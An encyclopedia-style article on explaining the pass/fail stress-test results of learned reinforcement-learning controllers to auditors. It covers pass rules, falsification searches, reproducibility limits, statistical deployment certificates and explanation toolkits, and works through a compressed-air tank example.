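# Explaining pass/fail stress-test results of learned controllers to auditors

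## Learned controllers, stress tests and auditors

A controller is a device or program that keeps a machine on target, as a thermostat does for a room's temperature and cruise control does for a car's speed. A learned controller chooses its actions by a rule that was fitted in training, usually inside a neural network, rather than written by an engineer. Its makers can still put it through stress tests, which are fixed, repeatable trials under bad conditions that each end in a pass or fail. They can also attach to each result an explanation that an auditor can read: an annotated plot of the run, a map of the inputs that affect the controller's action, or a comparison with the actions of a familiar controller.

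Explaining pass/fail stress-test results of learned controllers to auditors draws on control engineering, software testing, safety assurance and explainable reinforcement learning, which is research on making trained decision-making systems understandable to people. No single work appears to define the practice as a whole.

### The feedback loop and the policy

Cruise control measures the car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, adjusts the throttle and measures again, perhaps ten times a second. Engineers call this a feedback loop. Each action changes the next measurement, so a small error can shrink over a few rounds or grow, and a rule that looks sensible at any one instant may still make the car repeatedly speed up and slow down.

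The classical rule for such a loop fits on one line:

$$u = K_p\, e + K_i \int e \, dt$$

Here $u$ is the throttle setting, $e$ is the gap between the set speed and the measured speed, and $K_p$ and $K_i$ are two numbers that an engineer tunes by hand. The first term responds to the current gap. The second responds to the accumulated gap, which lets it hold the speed on a long hill. An engineer can predict a fault from this equation before any test. If a climb is so steep that full throttle cannot hold the speed, the second term keeps growing throughout the climb, and the car will overshoot the set speed at the top.

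Reinforcement learning arrives at a rule by trial and error. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describes the set-up: an agent (here, the controller) receives a state, chooses an action, and gets back a new state and a number called the reward. The policy is the function that turns what the controller observes into an action. Researchers write it $\pi(s) = a$ if each state leads to exactly one action, and $\pi(a|s)$ if it yields only a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run. In the notation of Bekkemoen (2023), in *Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL)*, a run $\tau$ has the return

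$$r(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest average return over the runs it produces.

For cruise control, the engineer might subtract points for every km/h of error and a few more for fuel. The engineer writes the score and leaves the rule to training, but the score can be incomplete. Bekkemoen notes that it may miss drawbacks of deployment that are hard or impossible to express mathematically, which is one reason to stress-test a controller even when its training score is high. Training usually takes place in a simulator because trial and error on a real machine is impractical and sometimes unsafe, as Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) report for a controller of factory air compressors in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient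 Process Control*. If the stress tests run on the same simulator, its errors carry over into the results.

Training produces a long list of numbers, the network's weights. A small network with four inputs (speed, set speed, gradient, current throttle), two hidden layers of 64 units and one output has 4,545 of them. Anyone can inspect them and redo the arithmetic that turns the four inputs into a throttle setting. But no single weight stands for "hill" or "too slow", and nobody can foresee an overshoot at the top of the climb by reading the list. According to the University of York's safety assurance guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, lack of explainability can make learned models hard to analyse.

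### What a stress test consists of

A *scenario* is a fixed starting state with a fixed schedule of disturbances and faults. In a scenario for the cruise control, the car might start at 100 km/h on a level road, begin an 8 per cent climb at ten seconds, and have its speed sensor freeze from twelve to fourteen seconds.

A *deterministic stress test* runs one demanding scenario with all randomness fixed, so that repeating it gives the same result. Randomness can come from simulated gusts of wind, sensor noise, and the policy itself if it outputs only action probabilities. With such a policy, the tester either takes the most probable action every time or fixes the seed of the random-number generator.

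The run produces a *trace*, the recorded sequence of states, observations and actions. For the car, this is a table with a row for every tenth of a second. States and observations need separate columns because they differ while the sensor is stuck. The car loses speed but the reading stays the same. Without both columns, a reader could not see why the controller didn't open the throttle further.

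The *pass rule* is the function that turns a trace into pass or fail (the testing literature calls it a test oracle). Here it might require the true speed to stay between 90 and 110 km/h throughout. The *verdict* is the rule's result, pass or fail. If the speed drops to 88 km/h, the verdict is fail, with a margin (signed distance from the limit) of minus 2 km/h. An *explanation artefact* is a stored plot, map or table that shows a reader how the verdict came about. For example, a plot could show the speed curve and its permitted band, with the two seconds of sensor failure shaded and the point where the curve leaves the band marked.

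### Who reads the result

Bekkemoen argues that explainability makes sense only for a particular audience, because an explanation that helps an AI researcher may mean nothing to an end user. Researchers group these audiences by either role or expertise. The readers of a stress test have at least four different roles, and "auditor" can refer to any of them.

The developer must decide what to change. The failed climb may equally be due to a weakness in the policy, a reward that penalized fuel use too heavily, or a pass rule that no engine of that size could satisfy.

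An independent assessor, who did not build the controller, must decide whether the evidence supports the claim that it is safe. That claim is often presented in a safety case, which *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A bare list of passes could be valid without being comprehensible, so this definition gives some support for explaining results, though it does not require an explanation for each test. The guidance, from the University of York, also requires the assessor to ask whether the test data cover the defined operating scenarios and are separate from the training data. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the AMLAS method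 to reinforcement learning. It uses a delivery vehicle as its running example, and a demonstration on a physical robot was still future work when the paper appeared.

A regulator decides whether to admit a class of systems at all and what evidence every applicant must bring, within the duties the law already imposes. In aviation, these questions are still unsettled for learned controllers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, or EASA (2026), opened a new proposed issue of its Concept Paper on Artificial Intelligence for comment until August 12, 2026. This is the first issue to cover reinforcement learning, and it also covers "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. In a separate paper on its approach to AI in aviation, EASA holds that users, organisations and authorities all need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, and that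 the level of explanation should fit the safety context. This leaves open whether a routine pass needs any explanation. The engineering body IEEE has a more general transparency standard for autonomous systems, which *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes as setting measurable and testable levels. An assessor can apply these levels to a finished system, or a buyer can write them into a specification beforehand.

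The plant operator runs the machine and decides whether to switch the controller on, under what conditions, and when to take over by hand. A finding such as "loses speed if the sensor fails on a steep climb" is more useful to the operator than any account of the network. In its paper, EASA asks for a workable human role, with training, alerting, override and recovery, and warns that placing a person in the loop is not enough.

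### An action, a policy, a verdict

People who ask for an explanation of a controller may want quite different things, and it is easy to supply the wrong one.

An auditor with a failed test wants to know why this run failed under this pass rule, and the answer has to cover the policy, the car and the hill, and the rule. An explanation of a single action is too narrow. For example, the cruise control set the throttle to 100 per cent at 15.3 seconds because the speed had fallen and the sensor had just recovered. That explains a sensible action but not the failure, because the car had lost its speed earlier, while the throttle did not change. An explanation of how the controller weighs gradient against speed error in general is too broad, because it would cover thousands of situations that never arose on this hill.

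Nearly all the research explains either policies or single actions. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cutoff, and sorted them by what they explain: 176 address the policy, 90 a single action, and only 13 a sequence of interactions, the category closest to a test verdict. Saulières suspects that the field inherited this pattern from work on classifiers, where there is normally one decision or one model to explain and no run. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys and found a similar split: 192 papers on policies, 105 on actions, 11 on trajectories (their word for traces), and a few on the agent's objectives or learning process. One of the three was an earlier survey by Saulières and co-authors, so the two counts are not independent.

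Rachum and colleagues give a sample question about a trajectory, asking which timesteps were critical for the outcome. This is close to what an auditor asks, and a pass rule makes it more precise by fixing what counts as the outcome. But Rachum and colleagues also warn that an explanation of a single episode may overfit its circumstances. They focus on behaviour, meaning a pattern of actions that recurs over many runs, such as warehouse robots driving at each other and swerving at the last moment. They therefore define a behaviour measure as any function $m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$ that scores how strongly a policy shows the behaviour, computed from the policy's action probabilities and not from the consequences.

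A pass/fail verdict concerns the consequences of a controller's behaviour, so explaining the verdict is different from explaining the behaviour. Repeated failures connect the two. If an auditor sees the cruise control fail on twenty climbs, her question is about its behaviour, and twenty separate explanations of the runs may not answer it. *BXRL* formulates this problem and suggests some ways to adapt existing methods, but it does not yet provide a working explanation method.

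### Three views of what an auditor needs

One view is that a reproducible verdict is enough, because anyone can rerun the test, obtain the same trace and apply the same rule without trusting an account of how the controller works. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) applies this principle to AI agents that solve power-engineering tasks. A program recomputes the physics and lists the violations. The agent's written explanation stays on file but earns no points, because a fluent rationale can accompany an invalid solution.

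Others hold that every verdict needs an explanation. A developer cannot tell from a fail alone what to repair, and a controller could pass by luck. Bekkemoen argues more generally that figures such as accuracy and return indicate how well a system performs but are poor tools for finding and fixing its faults.

The third view is that the controller itself should be readable or proved safe. People who can read its rule don't need a separate explanation, and a proof can cover a range of conditions, whereas a test covers one scenario.

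Both of the first two positions are somewhat weaker than they look. Trashchenkov's objection is aimed at prose that the agent writes about itself, and it applies only partly to a plot that a program draws from the trace. As for the other position, rerunning a test establishes less than it seems to. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) argues that a perfect score on a check such as replay equality certifies the artefact and not the policy. The paper uses the policy's behaviour on fresh states as evidence about the policy.

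The value of an explanation depends largely on whether it is faithful, meaning that it describes what the controller actually computes. Bekkemoen finds the term used inconsistently, but a common measure is how often a simpler copy of the policy gives the same output as the original. An annotated plot is less likely to mislead an auditor than a map of influential inputs, because it mostly repeats the record and a reader can check it against the trace. The map describes the inside of the network, and if it is wrong, the auditor is worse off than with the verdict alone.

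A faithful explanation may still fail to improve a reviewer's judgement, and there is little evidence on whether such explanations help. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within explainable reinforcement learning, 55 tested their method on users, and 55 compared it with another explanation method. Bekkemoen distinguishes evaluation by computation alone, with people on simplified tasks, and with the intended users on the real task. The third kind is the most accurate and the most expensive, and here it would mean assessors judging real test results. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) addresses a related question, since fixing bugs is more the developer's job than the assessor's.

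The remaining disagreement is over whether a readable controller can control the machine well enough. Saulières counts 54 works that build a policy in readable form from the start, as rules, a decision tree or an equation, and 34 that train a readable surrogate, a second model that imitates the opaque one. Only a policy that is itself readable satisfies the third view, because with a surrogate the neural network still controls the machine. Bekkemoen allows that some problems may require a flexible model that nobody can interpret. The one-line rule shows that ordinary cruise control is not one of them. For any other machine, the answer depends on how much worse the readable version performs.

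## The case for relying on a reproducible verdict

People who would base an audit on reproducible verdicts start from the fact that a controller does harm only through its actions and their consequences. If a tank loses pressure, too little air went in, regardless of how the controller computed the compressor setting. An auditor can check whether the pressure stays above its limit during a sensor fault by simulating the fault and looking at the pressure.

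An auditor can rerun the stress test herself, so she doesn't have to take the developer's word for the result. The same test works on a hand-tuned controller, a neural network of any size and next year's retrained version, so their results can be compared. An explanation is another claim that somebody has to check, and a wrong one can persuade an auditor that a fail was harmless or that a pass was justified.

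Trashchenkov bases the power-engineering benchmark on the same argument, since correctness there is "a physical property, not a textual one". A protective relay, for example, disconnects a faulty line, and an agent may argue well for a relay setting that would cut off the wrong part of the network. A person who skims the argument will miss the error, and so will a language model that grades it, because nothing is wrong with the wording. The benchmark's recomputation covers 41 families of tasks, and a solution that breaks any hard constraint scores zero. These agents give a single answer to each task and do not run a feedback loop. For a controller, the simulator takes the place of the recomputation.

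### From a starting state to a verdict

*Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a deterministic test case as a pair $x = (s_0, \text{key})$, where $s_0$ is the starting state and the key fixes every pseudorandom draw the simulator makes. For a stress test, the tester can store the schedule of disturbances with the starting state.

An invented example shows the parts at work. A tank supplies compressed air to a factory. Its pressure $x$, in bar, changes each minute according to

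$$x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1\,(u - d)$$

where $u$ is the controller's action, the air that the compressor puts in, and $d$ is the air that the factory draws off. The controller aims for 7 bar. A simple formula stands in for its neural network:

$$u = 5 + 4\,(7 - y)$$

Here $y$ is the measured pressure, and the compressor limits $u$ to the range from 0 to 12.

In the scenario, the pressure starts at 7 bar, demand is 8 throughout, and the sensor reads 0.3 bar too high. Nothing in this tank is random, so the key has no effect. The pass rule requires the true pressure to stay at or above 6.0 bar for 20 minutes.

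At the start the sensor shows 7.3 bar. The controller therefore sets $u$ to 3.8, well below the demand of 8, and the pressure drops by 0.42 bar in the first minute. The trace continues like this:

| Minute | True pressure (bar) | Sensor reading (bar) | Action $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.000 | 7.300 | 3.80 |
| 1 | 6.580 | 6.880 | 5.48 |
| 2 | 6.328 | 6.628 | 6.49 |
| 3 | 6.177 | 6.477 | 7.09 |
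| 4 | 6.086 | 6.386 | 7.46 |
| 5 | 6.032 | 6.332 | 7.67 |
| 6 | 5.999 | 6.299 | 7.80 |
| 20 | 5.950 | 6.250 | 8.00 |

The pressure first falls below the limit at minute 6 and settles near 5.95 bar, where supply and demand balance. The verdict is fail. For a rule of the form "always at or above the limit", the margin is the smallest gap between the value and the limit at any time in the run:

$$\text{margin} = \min_{0 \le t \le T} \bigl(x(t) - c\bigr)$$

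With the limit $c$ at 6.0 and the horizon $T$ at 20 minutes, the margin is −0.05 bar.

The pass rule has to use the true pressure. The sensor reading never drops below 6.25 bar, so the controller would pass comfortably if the rule used the readings instead.

The auditor can also change one condition of a repeatable test and run it again. Without the sensor error, the controller passes by 0.25 bar, so she can attribute the failure to the error without examining the controller's internals. With the error restored and a horizon of only 5 minutes, the controller passes by 0.03 bar.

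### Pass rules as formulas, and the search for failures

Engineers often write pass rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for describing how signals behave over time. Its main operators are "always", written □, and "eventually", written ◇, each with a time window. The tank's rule becomes $\square_{[0,20]}\,(x \ge 6.0)$. The margin for "always" and "and" is the smallest margin among their parts, while for "eventually" and "or" it is the largest. A complicated requirement therefore still yields one number, though that number can mislead if the parts have different units. For example, if a formula combines engine speed in revolutions per minute with road speed, one signal may mask the other.

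*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) includes a requirement for a neural network that holds a magnet in the air at a target height. Between seconds 1 and 37, whenever the magnet is outside a small tolerance around its target, it must return to that range within two seconds and stay there for one second. A program can check this at every sample of a long trace, which would be tedious to do by eye.

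The margin also makes it possible to search for failures, a process researchers call falsification. A program simulates a scenario, reads the margin and then tries another scenario that should lower it, repeating this until the margin is below zero. On the tank, sensor errors of 0, 0.1 and 0.2 bar give margins of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. All three verdicts are passes, so only the falling margins indicate that the search is getting closer to the failure at 0.3 bar.

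The report by Khandait and colleagues covers the 2026 round of a yearly competition between falsification tools. The eight tools tried to break each requirement in ten trials of at most 1,500 simulations each. One requirement was that a simulated car stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random testing found no failing input in any trial. Part-X, a search method that keeps dividing the input space into smaller regions, found one in every trial, after about 35 simulations on average. Part-X estimated that at most 0.07 per cent of the input space fails. A system can therefore pass thousands of random tests and still have a failure that a directed search finds in minutes.

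Part-X found failing inputs for the magnet in all ten trials. None of the tools that reported results found any for a steam condenser controlled by another neural network. That is some evidence in favour of the condenser controller, but its strength depends on how good the searches were.

### A pass rule from stability theory

Testers cannot always state a limit. In *A Test Oracle for Reinforcement Learning Software*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) describe two controllers that balance a pendulum. One takes 10 seconds on average and overshoots by up to 15 degrees, while the other takes 15 seconds and overshoots by at most 5. Neither is plainly incorrect, so a tester cannot tell from either one whether the software that trained it has a bug.

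Zhang and colleagues' solution relies on Lyapunov functions, which act as a kind of energy for a control system. If a system is stable, its Lyapunov function falls at every step until the system comes to rest. For a linear system with state $X$, the function has the form $V(X) = X^T P X$, and standard tools can compute the matrix $P$. Zhang and colleagues generate 20 random linear systems that they know can be stabilized and use the training software to produce a controller for each, rewarding lower values of $V$. They then start each controller from 800 random states and measure the share of starts in which $V$ falls after one step. A controller counts as good if this share reaches a first threshold, and the software passes if the share of good controllers reaches a second.

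The rule was tested on 112 versions of three training programs, half with bugs. At one setting, it caught 45 of the 56 buggy versions and wrongly flagged 15 clean ones. At a more lenient setting, it caught 34 and flagged no clean ones. Three people who judged recorded runs by eye caught 38 but also flagged 38 clean versions, which is no better than chance.

These figures make the automatic rule look somewhat better than it is. The 56 clean versions are the three original programs plus copies with irrelevant instructions added, so the absence of false alarms is effectively a result about three programs. Only three of the buggy versions contain bugs from real projects. The human judges reported spending about six hours on 672 traces, or roughly half a minute on each, and a version counted as buggy if even one of its traces looked abnormal.

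The rule is also a test of training software, and an auditor could not simply apply it to a stress test of one controller. In the failing tank run, for example, the pressure gets 40 per cent closer to its resting point of 5.95 bar every minute, so the system is stable in the Lyapunov sense, but that resting point is below the limit.

### Reruns that disagree and rules that are wrong

The case for relying on a reproducible verdict depends on a second run giving the same result. Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Test Validators for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, point out that simulators of vehicles, aircraft and networks can produce different outputs from identical inputs, so a test may pass on one run and fail on the next. A fixed key removes only the randomness that the key controls. Results can still vary if two programs inside the simulator exchange messages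 at slightly different times in each run.

The tester can repeat the run and report how often it passes, but someone then has to decide how many passes are enough. The size of the margin helps show whether variation between runs could change the verdict. A variation of 0.01 bar cannot reverse a verdict with a margin of 0.25 bar, but it could reverse one with a margin near zero. If the tank test stopped after six minutes, it would fail with a margin of −0.001 bar. Storing the trace to two decimal places would round the lowest pressure to 6.00 bar and turn the same run into a pass.

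Programs also disagreed in the falsification competition, where the organisers check reported failures with an independent program. In one case the checker rejected inputs because a throttle angle was exactly 61.2 degrees, which the rules forbid. The original angles were slightly smaller, but the export to a text file had rounded them up. Another tool evaluated signals only at certain sample points, and the checker did not confirm some of its failures because it also evaluated the signals between those points. Part-X reported failing inputs in all ten trials for each of two fuel-control requirements, and the checker confirmed none of the twenty. Khandait and colleagues plan to review the discrepancies, partly to make sure that the checker has no bugs. Replaying a record can expose such a disagreement, but it doesn't show which program is right.

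A wrong pass rule is harder to notice because it gives the same wrong verdict every time. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, an agent has to find the faulty section of a power line from fault indicators and customer complaints. Three agents chose the same section, which fitted all the evidence, but the evaluator failed all three. Because of an off-by-one error, it required an indicator to register a current that would never reach it. The benchmark's self-check had missed the error because its reference solver used the same function.

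Trashchenkov now treats a failure shared by every agent as a reason to inspect the task and the evaluator. He also worked out answers by hand for three of the evaluators. An auditor could similarly run several unrelated controllers, including the installed one, through each scenario and examine the pass rule wherever all of them fail. This works only if the controllers are good enough that shared failures are rare. Trashchenkov also warns that a shared failure may reflect a blind spot common to all the agents, as happened with one battery-scheduling task.

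### Scenarios that suit the controller

A developer can get the tank controller to pass without faking anything, either by ending the test after five minutes or by setting the sensor error at 0.2 bar, where it passes by 0.05. Both tests are reproducible. The competition results for the levitating magnet show how much such choices can matter. For the same controller and requirement, Part-X estimated that between 48 and 88 per cent of inputs fail when the target height could change fairly freely, but at most 14 per cent when the target had to consist of exactly three constant segments.

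Some scenarios pass without testing anything. Jodat and colleagues give the example of an autopilot test in which the autopilot never engages. They learn rules from earlier test results that predict the verdict from the inputs alone, such as a pass for a car that drives at 20 km/h or less with no vehicles nearby. A tester can then skip the predictable tests and use the simulation time for the rest. Rules with more than 90 per cent confidence predicted verdicts with an average accuracy of 89 per cent. When inconsistent simulators gave conflicting verdicts on the same tests, the accuracy of the learned rules varied by only about 4 per cent on average. But some predictions will be wrong, so a skipped test shouldn't appear in the audit record as a pass.

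Betten and colleagues try to remove the dependence on any one controller. Most methods for testing policies search for scenarios in which the particular policy under test fails. Theirs takes candidate scenarios from any source, runs a set of $m$ different policies on each, and scores the scenario by the share that fail:

$$\text{difficulty}(x) = \mathbb{I}(\text{at least one policy passes}) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} O(x, \pi_j)$$

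where $O$ is 1 for a fail and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If four of five policies fail, the score is 0.8. If all five fail, it is 0, because the scenario may be impossible. To keep the suite varied, the method sorts scenarios into cells by two measurements of the resulting behaviour and keeps the hardest scenario in each cell. In four simulated environments, the resulting suites exposed more weaknesses than scenarios selected with a single policy.

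An auditor can reuse such a suite on controllers that its makers never saw, which makes favourable selection harder. But the suite assumes that the policies used for selection are strong and differ from one another, and the difficult scenarios aren't necessarily likely ones. The method also discards every scenario that defeats all of those policies, although these are the cases Trashchenkov would inspect. The plant operator needs to know if no available controller can hold the pressure when demand doubles.

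Importance-driven testing instead concentrates on states where the choice of action most affects the outcome. In the tank, this would mean few runs at 7 bar with low demand and many near 6 bar. The approach relies on the tester ranking the states correctly, which usually requires a good model of the plant.

Fuzzing is another source of scenarios. It generates large numbers of varied inputs in the hope of causing a crash. Until recently there was little basis for comparing fuzzing methods, because studies used different settings, baselines and measures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) tests five methods and plain random testing in the same three environments, which range from a toy car on a hill to the driving simulator CARLA. It compares how many crashes they find, how varied the crashes are, the resources each method uses and how useful the crashes are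 afterwards. It also finds that developers can use the crashes to make an agent more robust, which is presumably the first use they would want to make of them.

However, a pass means less once the developer has trained the controller on that scenario. Suppose training on the tank test taught the controller to subtract 0.3 bar from every sensor reading. It would then pass the test by 0.25 bar, but whenever the sensor was accurate, it would hold the pressure 0.3 bar higher than before.

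Trashchenkov's defence is to publish the program that generates test cases but keep the random seed private, so people can inspect how cases are generated without knowing which ones will appear. In a trial, the generator produced 328 cases, all of them solvable, and in 40 of the 41 families all eight cases were different. Three agents scored at least as well on fresh cases as on the public ones, so there was no sign that they had memorized the public set.

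This protection also weakens the case it supports, because outsiders cannot check individual verdicts on the hidden cases. Detailed results would reveal the answers, so the benchmark releases only totals for these cases. Disclosing the seed would let outsiders check the verdicts, but the test could not be used again. An auditor could keep the seed secret until she has given her verdict, then publish the seed and draw a new one for the next version of the controller, though outsiders would have to trust her until she published it.

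### Conditions outside the suite

A finite suite leaves nearly all possible scenarios untried. Suppose the sensor error in the tank can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5 bar and demand anywhere between 5 and 9. The controller fails the 20-minute test in about a quarter of this range, yet ten scenarios drawn at random would all pass about 6 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, if $n$ independent random tests all pass, one can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below $3/n$. Ten passes give a bound of roughly 26 per cent by the exact formula, and 400 passes give 0.75 per cent.

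Even that bound holds only for conditions like those in the tests. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020), Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer trained a neural network to keep a simulated aircraft on a taxiway using a camera on its wing. They ran 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud cover. After 20 seconds, the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centre line.

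They then searched for small changes to the camera image that would steer the aircraft more than 10 metres off the line. The network sees a grey image of 128 pixels. When the search could alter each pixel by at most 2.7 per cent of the brightness range, it found no failure. At 2.8 per cent it found one that took 26 steps, and at 4 per cent one that took 11. The 400 good runs had not revealed this weakness.

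The practical importance of the discovery is less clear. The search used a verification tool to compute the pixel changes that would disturb the steering most, and it assumed that smaller changes are more likely. Real taxiways have skid marks and puddles, but nobody had measured how often these produce such changes. Such a search can prove that a failure exists in the simulator, but estimating how likely the failure is requires a justified model of the disturbances.

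Some tools estimate how much of the input space fails. Part-X fits a statistical model to the margin in each region and calculates 95 per cent confidence bounds on the failing share. These bounds call for caution. In the same competition, one requirement concerned the gap between the last two cars in a line of five. Part-X found no failing input and put both bounds at zero. CRLFal, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to search for failures, found failing inputs in eight of ten trials with the same input format, and the organisers' checker confirmed all eight. Khandait and colleagues do not analyse the bounds in depth, but the failing region may have been too small for the statistical model to detect, in which case a bound of zero is weak evidence that rare failures are absent.

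Another way to choose tests is to look for conditions where a design's assumptions fail. Engineers often design controllers with a linear model, in which doubling the input doubles the response. Control theory can predict the system's behaviour while this assumption holds, so testing is most useful where it fails. *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates inputs of increasing size and speed and measures how far the response departs from linear behaviour. On a drone, a laboratory motor and a light aircraft, the tests pushed actuators to their limits, as intended. The researchers also published their scripts and stored traces, so others can reproduce the figures without repeating every simulation.

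The tank has such a limit. Its compressor cannot deliver more than 12, and the failing run never needed more than 8. If demand rose to 13 with a working sensor, the linear formula would predict that the pressure settles at 5 bar, but it would actually keep falling by 0.1 bar a minute until the tank was empty. Tests at lower demand would never reveal this, but anyone who knew about the limit would know to test beyond it. A neural network's training may leave no list of assumptions to test, but the limits of the plant are still known and are a reasonable place to start.

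### A statistical certificate for the whole controller

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) uses stress tests to decide whether to deploy a learned controller. The possible answers are deploy, do not deploy, and abstain, which leaves the plant to a conventional controller. The operator first draws up a "deployment contract" that specifies the mix of conditions the controller must handle (70 per cent normal and 30 per cent stressful in the experiments), the highest acceptable failure rate $\epsilon$ (5 per cent), the tolerated risk $\alpha$ of a wrong "deploy" decision (10 per cent), and the fallback controller.

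The method then looks for the boundary between conditions the controller can handle and conditions it cannot, with most simulations near the parts of the boundary that are likely under the contract. From the results, a second neural network estimates the controller's risk, $\hat p$. This estimate could be too low, so the method corrects it using 500 other controllers whose safety is already known from fresh simulations. For each of these it calculates

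$$s = \max(0,\; y - \hat p)$$

where $y$ is 1 if the controller fails in more than 5 per cent of contract conditions and 0 otherwise. The score is high when an unsafe controller looked safe. The method sorts the 500 scores, takes the 451st smallest as a correction $q$, and deploys the new controller only if $\hat p + q \le \epsilon$. If $\hat p$ alone is above $\epsilon$, the answer is do not deploy, and in the remaining cases it is abstain.

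Under the stated assumptions, the probability that a controller is both unsafe and deployed by the method is at most 10 per cent. On a simulated paper mill and a standard simulation of a chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the deployed controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative. The method reached a definite decision in 88.6 per cent of cases and needed about 152 simulations per boundary search.

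This tells an auditor more than a list of passes does, but the guarantee is weaker than it may sound. It covers the procedure's average record over many controllers and doesn't give the probability that the one she is auditing is safe. The 10 per cent also limits the probability that a controller is both deployed and unsafe, not the share of deployed controllers that are unsafe. If the method deployed only half of the controllers, up to a fifth of those could be unsafe without breaking the bound. If fewer than one in ten candidates were unsafe, deploying all of them would satisfy it.

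Failure here is judged by a score that combines the rate of limit violations, the severity of the worst cases and the recovery time, with weights based on knowledge of the field. A run that briefly breaks a limit can therefore still count as a success. An auditor who cares about one hard limit, such as 6.0 bar, would need to replace this score with her own pass rule.

The most demanding assumption is that the new controller comes from the same population as the 500 used for the correction. Jang and colleagues name selection as one way to violate this assumption. An operator violates it by training twenty controllers and submitting the one with the best results, which is a common way to choose a controller.

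The certificate also depends on the simulator and the contract. When the actual conditions differed from the contract by 10 per cent, the share of unsafe deployments rose from 4.4 to 7.2 per cent. With a 30 per cent difference it reached 19.4 per cent, nearly twice the nominal limit. Regular recalibration reduced the last figure to 9.2 per cent. Jang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the simulator against the real plant and running the learned controller in shadow mode, where it computes its actions alongside the existing controller but doesn't operate the machine.

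## The case for explaining every verdict, and the annotated time-series plot

A developer who reruns the failed tank test will get the same fail, but she still has to decide whether to recalibrate the sensor, retrain the policy or buy a bigger compressor. People who want an explanation with every verdict, including passes, think the test record should help her decide. They also doubt that an auditor can contest a result given only a pass or fail and a margin.

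Some failures are easy to understand without help. *Search-based Trace Diagnostic for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Caldas, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car that may brake harder than 3 m/s² only if a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away. In one run it brakes that hard too early, which an engineer can see from two curves. Another requirement applies when a second car is near the middle of the lane, less than 2 m ahead and less than 1.5 m to the side. The sideways gap must then exceed 1 m within a second. When a run breaks this requirement, the checking program reports a violation but doesn't identify which condition mattered. Plots of the separate signals don't make this obvious either, because the conditions all hold at once only briefly.

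Long traces add to the difficulty. Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022), in *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, worked with a satellite developer whose 361 traces averaged 438,224 records each. Most checking programs return only true or false, so engineers search the records by hand, a slow process that can miss the actual cause.

An auditor who wants to dispute a verdict needs to know what it is based on. If the tank's pass rule had used the sensor reading, a rerun would only repeat the mistaken pass, but a plot of the reading alongside the true pressure would give the auditor grounds to object. The developer might dispute a fail by arguing that demand never reaches 8 in this factory. Defenders of the bare verdict can point out that the trace already contains everything needed for these objections. Someone could find it by reading the tank's 21 rows, but nobody will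 read a trace of 438,224 rows.

### Passes that hide a problem

The five-minute version of the tank test shows why a pass may need explaining. Its small positive margin does not show that the pressure is still falling toward the limit when the test stops. A reader would notice this at once on a plot of the pressure.

A controller can also pass for a bad reason. A tank policy might receive the time as an input and be trained on runs in which demand always jumps at minute 3. It could then learn to speed up the compressor at minute 3 regardless of the pressure, and it would pass any test with a jump at that minute. One clue in the plot would be that the compressor speeds up before the sensor reading moves.

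Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, argue that a good average score is weak evidence about conditions outside the tests, since an agent may have exploited details of the simulator. They studied an agent that plays a strategy game by predicting the results of possible moves. Testers wrote rules that its predictions should never break, for example that a damaged base cannot regain health. In a user study, AI researchers found previously unknown flaws in the agent's reasoning. This supports the worry that a pass can hide flaws, but the method needs an agent that plans ahead in terms people can read, and a policy that turns sensor readings directly into a throttle setting makes no predictions to check.

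*xSRL* (2024), a framework for explaining trained agents, starts from the stronger hypothesis that safety in reinforcement learning is intrinsically tied to explainability. The tank test exposed an unsafe controller without any explanation of the policy, which counts against the strongest reading of that hypothesis. Explanation is more useful for deciding what to do next.

The practical objection to explaining every verdict is that an assessor can't study thousands of plots, and nearly every run in a large suite may pass. But a program can draw a plot for each run with little computation, and the assessor can then read those for the fails, the passes with small margins and a random sample of the rest. She can still look up the plot for any other verdict that someone questions.

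### ARLIN

An early attempt to use explanation for assurance came from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. In *Utilizing Explainability Techniques for Reinforcement Learning Model Assurance*, Tapley, Gatesman and colleagues (2023) present ARLIN, an open-source toolkit for finding weaknesses in a trained policy before deployment. Raz, Nolan and colleagues (2021) had already combined tests with explanation for high-speed aerospace vehicles in *Test and Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning via Robustness Testing and Explainable AI*.

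ARLIN runs the policy and records each step, including the probability of the chosen action and the return the policy's network predicts. It then groups similar steps into clusters and calculates averages for each. It also draws a map of how the policy moves between clusters, so a user can trace the routes into a failure.

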